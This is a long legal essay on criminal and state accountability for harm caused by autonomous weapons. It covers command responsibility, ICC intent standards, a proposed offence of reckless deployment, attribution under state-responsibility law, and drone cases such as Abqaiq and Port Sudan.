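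A ministry can also buy a weapon that keeps no logs, even though logging is technically feasible. Perry World House's *Designing Lawful Military AI* asks why armed forces do not apply established systems-engineering practices to AI to the same extent as to conventional weapons. The colonel who receives the weapon has no records to check. Under "had reason to know", she is safe from liability until someone complains. Under "should have known", she must use whatever other means she has, such as sending a drone or a patrol to inspect the trucks she has hit, but she may have none in a town she cannot enter. The minister who approved the purchase is even better protected, because a civilian superior who did not know is liable only for disregarding clear information, and he has ensured that there is none.

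Responsibility is hardest to establish in law when knowledge is split among contractors. One company trains the model and knows what confuses it, another tests it in open country and knows how the 2% figure was reached, and a third surveys the traffic in the town and knows about the plumbers. Their combined knowledge shows that about 15% of attacks will go wrong, but no single person knows this. Coco calls this the problem of many hands, and pairs it with a "problem of many things", since large and varied sets of training data also shape what a system does. In 1987 an American appeals court allowed jurors to convict a bank by adding together what its employees knew. The ICC, however, tries only individuals, so it must find that one person either knew or was culpable for not knowing.

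The colonel meets the "should have known" test if she could have combined the three companies' answers and did not try. She does not meet it if their contracts kept the answers from her, or if she reasonably assumed that someone above her had already combined them. An official who divided the work so that nobody would know was at most wilfully blind about a weapon that other people would later launch. Because he is usually not their superior, command responsibility usually does not apply to him, whatever he suspected.

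## Charging the commander as a perpetrator

A prosecutor who cannot find a guilty subordinate can charge the commander with committing the crime herself. Under this theory, the munition was her weapon, so the court need not decide whether software can be a subordinate. People who command nobody, such as programmers, can also be directly liable. But the prosecutor must prove more about the accused's state of mind, because carelessness, which may satisfy the "should have known" test for command responsibility, is not enough for direct liability.

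### Committing a crime with a machine

Article 25 of the Rome Statute makes a person liable for committing a crime alone, jointly with others or through another person, and for ordering or assisting it. The blog Rethinking SLIC applies several of these forms of liability to autonomous weapons and finds problems with each. For example, committing a crime through another person requires a human being whose will the accused controls, so it does not cover the use of a munition.

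If the munition is a tool, a commander who uses it to kill civilians has committed the crime alone. The Statute's phrase "through another person" covers a different case, in which a commander hides a known defect from her operator so that he launches in good faith. The Statute allows her to be convicted even if he is innocent, so his ignorance does not defeat this charge as it would a charge of command responsibility. The prosecutor must still prove her own intent.

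ICC judges also hold leaders liable for crimes that they commit through an organisation. In the case against Germain Katanga and Mathieu Ngudjolo, two Congolese militia leaders, the ICC (2008) described an organisation that functions "as if it were automatic" whoever carries out the order, so its leaders can count on compliance. The doctrine concerns replaceable people, and Rethinking SLIC notes that a member of the organisation must still carry out the crime, so the doctrine may not cover a fleet of munitions, even though the fleet seems to fit the court's description.

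In *The Combatant's Stance* (2016), the American law professor Jens David Ohlin argues that soldiers who face a sophisticated autonomous weapon will have to ascribe beliefs and goals to it to predict what it will do, just as they do with a human enemy. This does not relieve anyone of responsibility, and the commander can be guilty of perpetrating a war crime through the weapon whether or not the weapon counts as an agent. His argument is a good answer to the claim that "the system chose", because describing the machine as choosing may help an enemy survive it but does not change what the commander chose. Ohlin thought the law was much weaker where the commander had been reckless, and he expected many such cases.

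Some scholars doubt that the weapon's attack is the user's act. In *Countering the Humans vs AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, Marta Bo, a researcher in international law, cites Paola Gaeta, who finds it unclear whether an attack that results from a system's failure can count as the act of its user or commander. This doubt seems excessive for a munition that stays within its assigned area and target category, since hitting the wrong place with a stray shell is still the gunner's act. The doubt has more force if the munition leaves the area and attacks something that nobody set it to look for.

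### Three colonels and two crimes

Suppose three colonels each launch a truck-hunting munition over the same town. Adler wants to kill civilians, so he enters a target profile that matches the minibuses people take to market. Brandt wants to destroy one armed pickup parked among the stalls. He is nearly certain the munition will hit it and the blast will kill about thirty shoppers, whose deaths he regrets. Costa wants to destroy only armed pickups, but she launches despite having read a staff report that 15% of the munition's attacks in this town hit harmless trucks.

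Article 8 of the Rome Statute contains two crimes that might fit. To prove the crime of attacking civilians, the prosecutor must show that the accused directed an attack whose object was civilians taking no direct part in hostilities, and that the accused intended them to be its object. The prosecutor does not have to show that anyone died. To prove the crime of launching a clearly excessive attack, the prosecutor must show that the accused launched an attack knowing that it would cause incidental civilian harm clearly excessive in relation to the "concrete and direct overall military advantage anticipated". The Statute contains this second crime only for wars between states, so only the first charge is available in a civil war.

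Adler is guilty of attacking civilians, even if the minibus turns out to be empty. He is guilty even though the munition selected the particular minibus, because he set it to search for minibuses.

Whether Brandt is guilty depends on the charge. His target was a military vehicle, so he can deny that civilians were the object of his attack. In their 2022 report for the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, Bo, Bruun and Boulanin treat near certainty that civilians will die as enough for the mental element. But in her later reply to Heller, Bo describes these crimes as requiring direct intent, meaning the attacker must aim to cause the harm. The charge of a clearly excessive attack avoids this dispute because its definition requires knowledge. Brandt is guilty of that charge if thirty deaths are clearly excessive for one pickup, as they surely are unless somebody very important is in it.

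Costa did not intend to attack civilians, and she did not know that this attack would harm any. When she launched, she rightly thought the munition was more likely than not to hit an armed pickup. If a prosecutor charged her whole campaign instead of a single launch, he could show that some harm to civilians was nearly certain. But 40 launches should destroy about 34 armed pickups and hit about six harmless ones, and few judges would call that *clearly* excessive.

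### How the ICC excluded recklessness

Costa's acquittal follows from Article 30, which requires intent and knowledge for every crime in the Statute unless the Statute provides otherwise. A person intends a consequence if she means to cause it or "is aware that it will occur in the ordinary course of events". The dispute has been over how certain the consequence must be to meet the "will occur" standard.

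ICC judges at first accepted *dolus eventualis*, the civil-law relative of recklessness, when they confirmed charges in January 2007 against Thomas Lubanga, a Congolese militia leader accused of using child soldiers. Badar recounts that they distinguished between degrees of risk. If the risk was substantial, they could infer intent from the accused's awareness of it and decision to go ahead. If it was low, Porro explains in a lecture, the accused must have clearly or expressly accepted that the crime might follow. Costa might have avoided liability even under this test, since 15% is arguably a low risk and she hoped it would not materialise.

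In June 2009, the judges who confirmed the charges against Bemba held that Article 30 covers neither *dolus eventualis* nor recklessness. The same decision read "should have known" as an active duty to inquire. It therefore increased commanders' exposure to liability for their subordinates' crimes while reducing it for risks they took themselves. That combination is odd when an officer's subordinates are increasingly machines. The trial judges in Lubanga and Katanga also required practical certainty. In 2014, the ICC's appeal judges in Lubanga held that "will occur" refers to events of which there is "virtual certainty".

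None of these decisions concerned an officer who took a risk with an unreliable weapon, so a prosecutor could try to distinguish them. Badar quotes the German scholar Kai Ambos, who objected that the Bemba judges' understanding of *dolus eventualis* "is by no means the only one" and that stricter versions might fit Article 30. SIPRI notes a debate over whether the word "intentionally" in Article 8 has a separate meaning that could include *dolus eventualis*. Both arguments are unlikely to succeed, because it would be strange if "intentionally" required less than "intent and knowledge", and the court's case law has consistently gone against *dolus eventualis* since 2009.

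### Galić and Additional Protocol I

Additional Protocol I instead uses the word "wilfully". Under Article 85, an attacker who wilfully makes civilians the object of attack commits a war crime if the attack causes death or serious injury. The ICRC's commentary extends "wilfully" to someone who is not certain of a result but accepts that it may happen, though not to someone who is merely negligent.

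The Yugoslavia tribunal adopted this reading in its judgment on Stanislav Galić, a Bosnian Serb general whose troops besieged Sarajevo. In 2003 the trial judges held that an attacker who recklessly attacks civilians acts wilfully. They added that where a victim's status is in doubt, the prosecution must show that no reasonable person could have believed the victim was a combatant. The appeal judges in the Strugar case repeated in 2008 that the mental element includes recklessness. But Galić's trial judges found that he had ordered a campaign of deliberate sniping and shelling, so they would have convicted him under the stricter test too.

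Recklessness alone is not enough to convict Costa. She aimed at armed pickups, and the court must still find that she made civilians the object of her attack. Bo (2022), in *Three Individual Criminal Responsibility Gaps with Autonomous Weapon Systems*, argues that errors by these weapons are more likely to produce indiscriminate attacks, which strike military targets and civilians without distinction, than direct attacks on civilians. The laws of war prohibit indiscriminate attacks, but neither the Protocol nor the Rome Statute defines a separate war crime of breaching the principle of distinction in this way. Judges have instead treated them as attacks on civilians, in Galić and Blaškić and more recently in the ICC's judgment on the Congolese commander Bosco Ntaganda. Bo finds this awkward, because someone who fails to aim properly has a different state of mind from someone who aims at civilians.

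Not every error makes an attack indiscriminate. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) argues that critics who call autonomous weapons too unreliable to be lawful misunderstand the principle, which forbids attacks directed at civilians and attacks that are indiscriminate by nature. A weapon that hits the right kind of truck 85% of the time is hard to call indiscriminate by nature. Costa's use of it might still be indiscriminate if she could have excluded the builders' yard from the search area but did not bother to.

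| Colonel | State of mind | ICC: attacking civilians | ICC: clearly excessive attack | Protocol, as the Yugoslavia tribunal read it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adler | Wants civilians dead | Guilty | Unnecessary charge | Guilty if anyone dies or suffers serious injury |
| Brandt | Nearly certain that about thirty will die | Disputed | Guilty if the deaths are clearly excessive | Guilty if the deaths are excessive |
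| Costa | Knows of a 15% risk | Not guilty | Not guilty | Possibly guilty, if civilians die and her attack was indiscriminate |

The court most likely to convict Costa, the Yugoslavia tribunal, closed in 2017, but national courts remain. The Protocol's parties must try or extradite people suspected of its gravest breaches, whatever their nationality, and SIPRI notes that a state may accept *dolus eventualis* under its own law. Some states also punish certain war crimes committed negligently. A new international tribunal could apply customary law. According to Crootof, courts applying that law have often had to supply a mental element themselves and have convicted people only for acting intentionally or recklessly. But Israel and the United States have not joined the Protocol, and an American officer like Costa would more probably face an ordinary charge of negligent killing or dereliction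 of duty than a war crimes charge.

### Failing to abort

An operator may launch a munition lawfully and become guilty afterwards. Suppose he watches it turn away from an armed pickup and towards a bus, and he has time to press the abort button but does not. The definitions of the crimes refer to "directing" and "launching" attacks, but he did nothing wrong when he launched.

Most national legal systems would allow a commander to be convicted as a perpetrator for failing to act if he had both the duty and the power to act. Bo finds such a duty in the laws of war, which require attackers to suspend an attack that they expect to be unlawful. The Protocol requires states to punish grave breaches that result from a failure to act under a duty. The drafters of the Rome Statute considered a general rule on omissions but dropped it, and scholars disagree about what that implies. Omission liability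 also usually applies to crimes defined by a result, such as a death. This creates a further difficulty under the Statute, which, unlike the Protocol, defines its crimes by conduct.

A prosecutor at the ICC could answer that someone who can still call off a munition is directing the attack until it hits. That seems right if the operator is watching one munition and has half a minute to call it off, but much less plausible if he is supervising forty. Saxon (2016), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems, Human Dignity and International Law*, warns that once these systems become too fast to supervise effectively, it may become impossible to prove the mental element.

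### Programmers

Heller thinks that spreading decisions among many people can make it easier to find a culprit, because only one of them needs to have had a guilty mind. He imagines a weapon that mistakes police uniforms for military ones and kills a group of policemen. The officer who activated the weapon didn't know it could not tell the uniforms apart, but the programmer who tested it did. Heller concludes that a court could convict the programmer of aiding and abetting.

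Heller's example is weaker than he suggests. An accomplice must assist someone else's crime, and the only other person who could have committed one here is the officer, who is innocent. At the ICC, an accomplice must also act "for the purpose of facilitating" the crime, whereas Heller's programmer presumably wanted the weapon to work and was too lazy or frightened to report that it did not. The prosecutor could instead charge the programmer with committing the crime through the innocent officer, but would then have to prove intent under Article 30. Knowing that a weapon has a flaw falls well short of being virtually certain that an officer will use it near policemen.

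Programmers who want the victims dead, or who know exactly how a customer will use their work, are easier to convict. In 2005 a Dutch court convicted the businessman Frans van Anraat of complicity in war crimes for selling Saddam Hussein's government the raw material for mustard gas. A software supplier who kept updating target profiles for an army he knew was hunting civilians would be in a similar position. Updates sent during a war would also be easier to connect to the armed conflict than code written in peacetime.

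### Heller, Bo and the size of the gap

Heller accepts that autonomous weapons will sometimes kill protected people in ways that no one foresaw, and that nobody will then be guilty. He objects that the same thing already happens with human attackers. A bombardier is not guilty if an unexpected wind carries his bombs into a village, and a drone operator is not guilty if he kills mourners at a funeral because he honestly takes them for Taliban fighters, even if his belief was grossly negligent. Heller therefore argues that the accountability gap is no reason to prohibit autonomous weapons unless Human Rights Watch and other critics can show that the weapons make it larger.

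He overstates what existing law covers in one respect. He lists recklessness among the states of mind that make a user guilty, but concedes in a footnote that the Rome Statute excludes it for direct liability. At the ICC, the liability gap therefore includes Costa, who knew the odds, as well as innocent users. This still supports his comparison, because a reckless artillery officer would also escape direct liability there.

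Bo objects to comparing human and machine error rates. Where people and machines work together, an error usually has several connected causes. People choose the training data, the software shapes what an operator sees, and the operator's mistake may be the predictable result of both. Counting that as a "human error" or a "machine error" is arbitrary and can be unfair. Bo cites studies of aviation accidents in which people kept blaming the pilot after automation had taken over much of the flying. She adds that the comparison requires figures on how often soldiers misidentify targets, which are lacking.

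Mistakes in war already go unpunished, but she refuses to accept this as a baseline because it results partly from how states wrote the law and their lack of will to enforce it. She expects charges to move towards failures of supervision and mental elements based on risk, and wants the law to account for how control is spread across the people who build and use a system.

Heller (2025) insists in his rejoinder, *The Fetishization of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, that the question is empirical. In his view, an army may use an autonomous weapon only where the weapon would comply with the laws of war at least as well as soldiers would, and the state that wants to use it must show this. He thinks weapons may meet this standard soon in the air and at sea, but perhaps never in dense cities. He cites psychological studies of how people make decisions under stress and statistics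 on how accurately soldiers shoot. He says little about Bo's proposals for criminal law.

Heller and Bo disagree less about accountability than their exchange suggests. Heller argues against a ban on autonomous weapons, and Bo argues for a change in criminal law. One can consistently hold that the existing accountability gap is no reason to ban these weapons but is a good reason to punish all reckless attacks. They do disagree about whether it is useful to compare soldiers with machines. Heller is right that armies must compare their options somehow, and Bo is right that they should compare a crew with the software to a crew without it.

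The existing figures do not settle the matter. Heller cites an estimate that misidentification caused 70% of civilian deaths in Afghanistan and Iraq, but this does not show how often soldiers misidentify what they attack. Even a reliable error rate would not measure the accountability gap, which also depends on the number of attacks and how often somebody is culpable for an error. If gunners make 1,000 attacks with a 20% error rate, and someone is culpable for one error in ten, nobody is guilty for the other 180 errors. If munitions have half that error rate but are cheap enough for 3,000 attacks, and someone is culpable for one error in fifty, the gap is 294 errors, over 60% larger despite the greater accuracy.

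To settle the dispute, researchers would need to compare attacks by crews with and without the software on the same kinds of targets in the same conditions. They would also need to know how many more attacks an army makes once it has the weapons, and what the people involved knew before each error. Armies hold most of that evidence, and courts have added none. When Bo wrote, she knew of no prosecution for a war crime committed with an AI-enabled targeting system.

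### An offence of reckless deployment

The obvious fix for Costa's case is to make recklessness sufficient for conviction. Rethinking SLIC suggests adjusting the intent requirement to cover commanders and programmers who recklessly design or deploy weapons that could commit atrocities. A legislature could write this as a separate offence. The prosecutor would have to prove both that the accused deployed the weapon, or approved its deployment, while aware of a serious risk that it would attack protected people, and that taking the risk was unjustified. The prosecutor would not have to prove that a subordinate committed a crime, or that the accused wanted or expected any particular death.

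Much would depend on how courts read "unjustified", because every attack in a town carries some risk to civilians. Costa could defend the risk she took by pointing to her own gunners' errors, but not if she had ignored an easy way to reduce the munition's errors. The laws of war already require something close to this of her, so the offence is less radical than it sounds.

A recklessness offence would miss many of the people it is meant for. The Asser Institute's *Autonomous weapons and the responsibility gap in the ICC Statute*, a summary of a 2021 article by Bo, reports that even *dolus eventualis* often could not be established when people work with these systems, because automation changes how they perceive risks. An operator who trusts the screen may never notice the danger he is supposed to have accepted. An officer who switched off the reporting could also escape an offence that depends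 on awareness. Vuletić's proposed offence of negligent deployment would cover both, but it would punish people who did not see the risk they were taking. Adding wilful blindness to the recklessness offence seems the better compromise, because it would cover the officer who avoided the truth without convicting the operator who missed it.

Saxon accepts that fairness limits criminal law, and opposes stretching those limits in ways that impair the dignity of the accused. He would rather have weapons designed so that people and software work as a team, and rely on state responsibility for much of the rest. His caution does not rule out an offence of reckless deployment, because Costa read the report and made a choice.

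Ohlin raised a different objection in 2013, before he wrote about autonomous weapons. He argued that if courts count recklessness as a form of intent, they blur the line between attacking civilians and causing collateral damage, on which the law of targeting depends. He preferred a separate war crime of recklessly attacking civilians. That offence would also apply to all weapons, whereas one confined to autonomous weapons would send Costa to prison for a risk that an artillery officer could take with impunity. If Heller is right that the gap in the law is old, the new offence should cover every weapon.

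States could add such a crime to the Rome Statute, but the amendment would bind only the members that accepted it. A national parliament could act sooner by changing its criminal code, though the first officers at risk of prosecution would then be that country's own.

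## State responsibility, and attacks no state admits to

A state can owe reparation for an unlawful attack even if none of its officers has committed a crime. The ICC would probably acquit Costa, the colonel who launched her munition knowing that 15% of its attacks in the town hit harmless trucks, but her government might still have to compensate the victims. The victims would have to show that the attack was legally the state's own conduct and that it broke one of the state's obligations. They would also have to prove who launched the munition, which can be very hard if the government does not admit it.

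### Weapons fielded by a state's own forces

The International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with commentaries* (2001) set out the general rules. Courts treat most of them as customary law, although they are not a treaty. Under Article 4, the conduct of any state organ is an act of the state, "whatever position it holds". An army is an organ, and so is the sergeant who presses the launch button. Under Article 7, this holds even if the organ exceeds its authority or disobeys instructions.

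Suppose Costa's munition leaves its search area and hits a school bus. Her brigade chose the weapon, set its limits and launched it, and all of that is the state's conduct. A court need not decide whether the software obeyed her, or whether it "chose" anything. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (Malik, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about cyber weapons, arguing that if a military command fields the system, attribution does not depend on "who or what executed the action". The paper adds that writers often make the claimant's task needlessly harder by relying on Article 8 instead.

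### Proxies, contractors and suppliers

Article 8 covers people who are not state organs but act on a state's instructions or under its direction or control. The International Court of Justice (ICJ), which hears disputes between states, set a strict test for control in a 1986 judgment on Nicaragua's case against the United States. The United States had financed, trained and armed the contra rebels, but the court held that this did not make their killings American acts, because Nicaragua had not proved that the United States had effective control of the operations in which the killings occurred. (In command responsibility, "effective control" means a superior's ability to prevent or punish crimes.) The United States was still responsible for its own support of the rebels. It was also responsible for mines laid in Nicaraguan ports in early 1984, because the men who laid them were paid by an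 American agency and followed its instructions.

In 1999, the Yugoslavia tribunal's appeal judges adopted a looser test in the case of Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb. They required only overall control of an organised armed group, meaning that the state equips or finances the group and also helps plan or coordinate its military activity. In 2007, the ICJ declined to use that test for state responsibility and applied its own instead.

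These tests matter when a government gives drones to a militia. Suppose it supplies fifty munitions, trains the crews and helps to plan the campaign, and one munition then hits a hospital. The government would probably be responsible under the overall control test, but not under the Nicaragua test unless it had directed that operation. If the munitions cannot fly until a government server approves each mission, however, the government controls every strike, and a claimant who obtained the server's logs might satisfy even the ICJ. A government that wanted to avoid responsibility would therefore supply munitions that needed no approval.

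Article 5 applies to bodies that the law empowers to exercise governmental authority (Hailes 2026, *Article 5*), so it would cover a company that a statute authorises to guard a border with armed drones. Under Article 11, a state becomes responsible for conduct that it acknowledges and adopts as its own, which gives a sponsor a legal reason not to publicly endorse its proxy's attacks. In 1980 the ICJ held Iran responsible on similar grounds after its leaders endorsed the students who had seized the American embassy in Tehran.

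Article 16 makes a state responsible for knowingly helping another state to commit a wrongful act. *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence* (Boutin, 2022) gives the example of a state that supplies an ally with AI-generated targets for the ally to check. If the ally bombs them without adequate human approval, the supplier can become responsible once it learns of this, for instance from repeated targeting mistakes. The rule can also apply to exporters of weapons and targeting software. It does not cover help to a non-state militia. A claimant would then have to rely on other rules, such as the ban on intervention that the United States broke in Nicaragua.

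### The argument that no human acted

A few scholars deny that a fully autonomous machine's conduct is attributable to a state. *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction* (Pacholska, 2022) cites J.-G. Castel and Matthew Castel, who hold that attribution would require direct and effective control over the machine's conduct.

The Commission's articles deal only with the conduct of human beings, acting alone or together. Boutin thinks an operator who sits in front of a screen with no real power to influence a weapon has arguably done nothing that a court could attribute to the state. She looks instead to decisions made further up the chain of command. For an air-defence gun in automatic mode, the relevant conduct is the decision to activate it and the choice of its limits. For software whose suggestions an operator cannot properly assess, it may be the decision to adopt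 the software. She concludes that there is no responsibility gap for states, although the relevant human conduct moves from operators to the people who make these decisions.

Pacholska reaches the same result more directly, because she argues that state responsibility does not depend on causation, whereas Boutin requires that human conduct helped to cause the breach. In Pacholska's view, a commander who cannot foresee that a weapon will engage only lawful targets breaks the law by using it, and his conduct counts as the state's. Her approach is better for claimants, because a government could otherwise keep disputing whether developers, updates or enemy jamming caused an error. But the difference should rarely decide a case, since launching the weapon is plainly one of the causes.

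Both also consider future weapons that could act beyond the rules people gave them. Boutin notes that a court might treat such a weapon as the state's agent under Article 8, but dislikes this because it would encourage people to think of machines as legal persons. Pacholska would accept calling the weapon an agent for this one purpose. She thinks it unfair to charge a commander because a weapon that had passed its tests malfunctioned. That concern seems misplaced, because a state can be responsible without anyone being charged.

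Boutin extends state responsibility to the years before a launch. A ministry's purchase of a weapon is an act of the state, and a state can breach its obligations without causing damage. States must therefore design military AI to comply with the laws of war, test what they buy, and stop or redesign a system that cannot comply. A state cannot excuse itself by deliberately avoiding knowledge of a supplier's product. These duties could cover the official who divided knowledge among three contractors, whom command responsibility usually cannot reach. In practice, few outsiders know what a ministry has bought, and other governments seldom complain about a weapon that has not hurt anyone.

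### Attribution without a breach

An attack that is clearly the state's may still not have broken any rule. Pacholska imagines a military base with a defence system that detects armed people as well as missiles. At night, villagers carrying machetes for protection approach the base as they flee an armed group, and they do not respond to warnings. In one version, the commander asks human sentries to check, they confirm the threat, and he authorises fire. In another, the system fires on its own. Both attacks are the state's, but she argues that only the second is unlawful, because in the first the commander took every feasible precaution and made an honest and reasonable mistake.

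Some scholars disagree because they read the rule against attacking civilians as objective, meaning that even a reasonable mistake breaks it. Pacholska finds modest support for the other reading. In 2005 a claims commission for the war between Eritrea and Ethiopia accepted that Eritrean shelling had destroyed civilian property, but found no evidence that Eritrea had intended to target civilians or had otherwise acted unlawfully. A 2017 English judgment on arms sales to Saudi Arabia described the rule as a ban on intentional attacks, and Israel, New Zealand and the United States have taken similar positions. Diego Mauri, an international lawyer writing in *Responsible Use of AI in Military Systems* (2024), reaches a similar conclusion from the duty to take precautions, which requires only what is feasible and reasonable. A "false positive" that no reasonable precaution would have prevented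 is therefore not a breach.

Human Rights Watch was therefore right in 2015 that the conduct of autonomous weapons is easy to attribute to the state using them, but this does not make the state responsible for every wrongful death. If the brigade in the valley had tested its munition properly and had good reason to think no civilians were there, the television crew's families might have no claim.

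How often this happens depends on what counts as feasible. In Pacholska's second version, the commander could have asked the sentries. A munition over a distant valley has no sentries nearby, so a government would say that nobody could have verified the target. The families could reply that the commander should have used a weapon with a radio link, since the duty to take precautions also covers the choice of weapon. This is a good reply, and it would move the dispute from the strike to the decision to use the munition.

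A government might also plead *force majeure*, an unforeseen event or irresistible force that makes compliance impossible. Pacholska writes that lawyers usually treat a simple mechanical malfunction as *force majeure*, but not a design failure. Under the Commission's Article 23, a state also cannot use this excuse if it assumed the risk. A snapped fin might qualify, but a misclassification by a weapon with a known error rate of 15% should not, because the army accepted that risk when it launched the weapon.

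Human rights courts might go further. Mauri cites a 2020 judgment in which the European Court of Human Rights found Finland in breach after a gunman killed ten people at a school. The authorities had no reason to know of a real and immediate risk to the victims, but the court held that they should have taken the man's gun under a "special duty of diligence". A court could extend this reasoning to a military system's errors. Mauri admits that this would stretch the law and would not apply to the United States, Israel, China or Russia, because they have not accepted the jurisdiction of such bodies.

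### Making states pay without proof of fault

A new treaty could instead require states to compensate victims without proof of fault. In 2016 Crootof proposed making states liable for "war torts", serious violations of the laws of war by their autonomous weapons, by analogy with domestic accident law. In 2022 she widened the idea to civilian harm from lawful attacks with any weapon. Mauri quotes her view that the lack of any duty to compensate such victims is "built into the structure" of the laws of war. The wider version is fairer, because a family's right to compensation should not depend on whether a gunner or a program mistook their truck for a target.

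Mauri calls his proposal "killer pays", after the environmental principle that the polluter pays. He models it on the 1972 convention on damage caused by space objects. Under that convention, a state that launches a satellite is absolutely liable if the satellite damages anything on the ground or an aircraft in flight, but liable only for fault if it hits another space object, whose owner was also engaged in a dangerous activity. Mauri would apply fault-based responsibility to malfunctions that a state should have foreseen and prevented, and strict liability to the remaining false positives. Victims could apply directly to a claims commission.

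One objection is that strict liability would let rich armies buy permission to kill by mistake. Mauri replies that armies would still have duties to test and supervise, and would face ordinary responsibility if they skipped them. The size of the payments would also matter. Suppose an army plans 300 attacks, and $2 million of extra testing would cut the error rate from 15% to 5%, or from 45 errors to 15. If the army pays $5,000 in compensation for each error, the testing saves it only $150,000. Testing would save the army money overall only if each error cost it more than about $67,000. Armies have often paid bereaved families much less than that, without admitting responsibility, and such small payments would do little to encourage testing.

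Enforcing such a treaty and getting states to join it are harder problems. The best-known claim under the space convention arose in 1978, when a Soviet satellite fell on Canada. According to Mauri, the Soviet Union paid half of what Canada claimed without expressly admitting liability. Only states can claim under that convention, and state immunity usually prevents a victim from suing a foreign government in a national court. Mauri also concedes that the first states to field autonomous weapons might never join his treaty. Governments accepted absolute liability for satellites when they expected few of them to hit anyone, whereas an army at war would expect to pay regularly.

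Strict liability would also give governments a stronger reason to deny that an attack was theirs. If fault no longer matters, a government can avoid paying only by disputing the damage or denying that the weapon was its own.

### What a wreck can prove

A government that wants to deny an attack can leave the drone unmarked, use a model that other armies also fly, or have a proxy launch it. Investigators then have to connect the wreck to a user and the user to an order. For cyber attacks, Malik and colleagues distinguish between showing whose system acted, who deployed it and who commanded the deployment, and point out that proving one does not prove the next. Strong technical evidence links Stuxnet, the worm that damaged Iran's centrifuges, to the United States and Israel, but no record of who authorised it has become public. American prosecutors relied on reused code and shared infrastructure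 to accuse six Russian military intelligence officers over NotPetya, malware that did about $10 billion of damage in 2017, but no document shows who authorised it to spread beyond Ukraine.

Investigators of a drone attack can use similar evidence:

| Evidence | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Airframe, engine and warhead | The design, and often the maker | Who owned it, since others may have bought or copied the model |
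| Serial numbers and circuit boards | The production batch and supply route | Whether the buyer passed it on |
| Range and angle of impact | Where it could have taken off | Who was at the launch site |
| Flight memory, if it survives | The route and programmed targets | Who entered them |
| Intercepted radio signals | Where the operator was | Almost everything, if the weapon flew without a link |
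| Software | Links to a maker's other products, recent updates and the target profile | Who gave the order |

A weapon's maker becomes weaker evidence of who used it as the model spreads to more countries. Russia bought Shahed drones from Iran in 2022, as Saxon writes in another chapter of *Responsible Use of AI in Military Systems*, and has since built its own versions, so a wrecked Shahed is no longer enough to identify the country that used it.

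### Abqaiq, Libya and Port Sudan

On 14 September 2019, drones and cruise missiles struck the Saudi oil plant at Abqaiq and a nearby oilfield, briefly halving the country's oil output. The Houthis, the Yemeni movement that Saudi Arabia was fighting, claimed the attack. Saudi officials displayed wreckage of Iranian-designed weapons and said they had come from the north, whereas Yemen is to the south. United Nations experts on Yemen later concluded that the Houthis were probably not responsible, because the weapons could not have flown that far from Houthi territory. The United States, Saudi Arabia and several European governments blamed Iran, which denied responsibility.

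The physical evidence did much to discredit the Houthi claim, but it did not publicly establish who ordered or launched the attack. The weapons seem to have flown to targets people had chosen in advance, so the attackers got deniability without using software to select targets.

The second case concerns a weapon that could select its own targets. A panel of experts on Libya reported to the United Nations (2021) on fighting near Tripoli in 2020, when forces loyal to the recognised government drove back those of the commander Khalifa Haftar. The panel wrote that armed drones or "lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had hunted down retreating troops and supply convoys. It said these systems were programmed to attack without a data connection to an operator. Al-Monitor's *Turkish drone sets international buzz over killer robots* (2021) describes STM as a Turkish state-owned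 company and says the Kargu-2 was "likely used".

The passage does not name the people who launched the munitions or describe a particular autonomous strike. If Turkish troops launched them, the attacks were Turkey's under Article 4. If the Libyan government's own forces launched them, the attacks were Libya's, and Turkey would be responsible only for its support unless it controlled the attacks. Either way, the attacks may have been lawful, because retreating soldiers are legitimate targets unless they have surrendered or can no longer fight.

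The panel did hold Turkey responsible for breaking the arms embargo, and listed the Kargu-2 among the weapons that Turkey had transferred. Its evidence for other shipments often came from conventional investigation. Three crew members of the freighter *Bana* testified that it had carried military equipment and ten Turkish soldiers from Turkey to Tripoli, and that someone had repeatedly switched off its tracking signal. Another ship changed its name and broadcast a false identification number. STM's chief executive later said that the Kargu could not attack unless an operator pressed a button, so the company evidently saw no advantage in saying that its weapon had acted alone.

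A third case involves a suspected sponsor. Drones attacked Port Sudan, the wartime seat of Sudan's government, for several days from 4 May 2025. Sudan blamed the United Arab Emirates, which it accuses of arming the paramilitary Rapid Support Forces, and cut off diplomatic relations. The Emirates denied involvement, and the paramilitaries did not claim the attacks. If the paramilitaries launched the drones, Sudan would have to satisfy the Nicaragua test to attribute the strikes to the Emirates. Proof that the Emirates had supplied the drones would not be enough.

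Sudan had already sued the Emirates at the ICJ for alleged complicity in genocide in Darfur. On 5 May 2025, the day after the first strikes, the court dismissed the case by nine votes to seven. The Emirates had joined the Genocide Convention with a reservation that excluded the court's jurisdiction, so the judges never examined the evidence of Emirati support. The ICJ can hear a case only if both states have consented in some form, so many accusations about drones will fail before anyone examines the wreckage.

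### How the ICJ approaches proof

When the ICJ does examine the facts, it allows inferences but requires strong ones. In October 1946, mines in Albanian waters damaged two British destroyers in the Corfu Channel and killed 44 sailors. Britain could not prove who had laid the mines. It suggested that Yugoslav ships had done so with Albania's help, but the court found the evidence too weak.

Britain still won in 1949. The court reasoned that a state often cannot get direct proof when its opponent controls the territory, so judges should be more willing to accept circumstantial evidence, as long as it leaves "no room for reasonable doubt". Albania had kept a close watch on the strait, and naval experts who visited the coast concluded that Albanian lookouts would have noticed the minelaying. The court inferred that Albania knew of the minefield and held it responsible for not warning the ships.

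Boutin cites the rule behind that judgment, under which a state may not knowingly allow others to use its territory to violate other states' rights. The rule could be very useful in cases of unclaimed drone attacks. If Saudi Arabia could prove that the Abqaiq weapons had taken off from Iran, it would not have to identify the unit that launched them. It could argue that nobody launches a salvo of cruise missiles from a heavily policed country without the government's knowledge. The argument is weaker for small drones that a few people can launch from a van.

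In the Oil Platforms case, decided in 2003, the United States failed to prove that Iran was responsible for damage to two ships during the Iran-Iraq war. A missile had hit an American-flagged tanker near Kuwait in 1987, and a mine had damaged an American frigate the following year. The United States blamed Iran for both and attacked Iranian oil platforms. When Iran sued, the United States pleaded self-defence, so it had to prove that Iran had attacked first. It offered satellite images and expert evidence on the missile, and showed that other mines found nearby had serial numbers matching known Iranian ones. The judges found the missile evidence insufficient and called the mine evidence "highly suggestive, but not conclusive".

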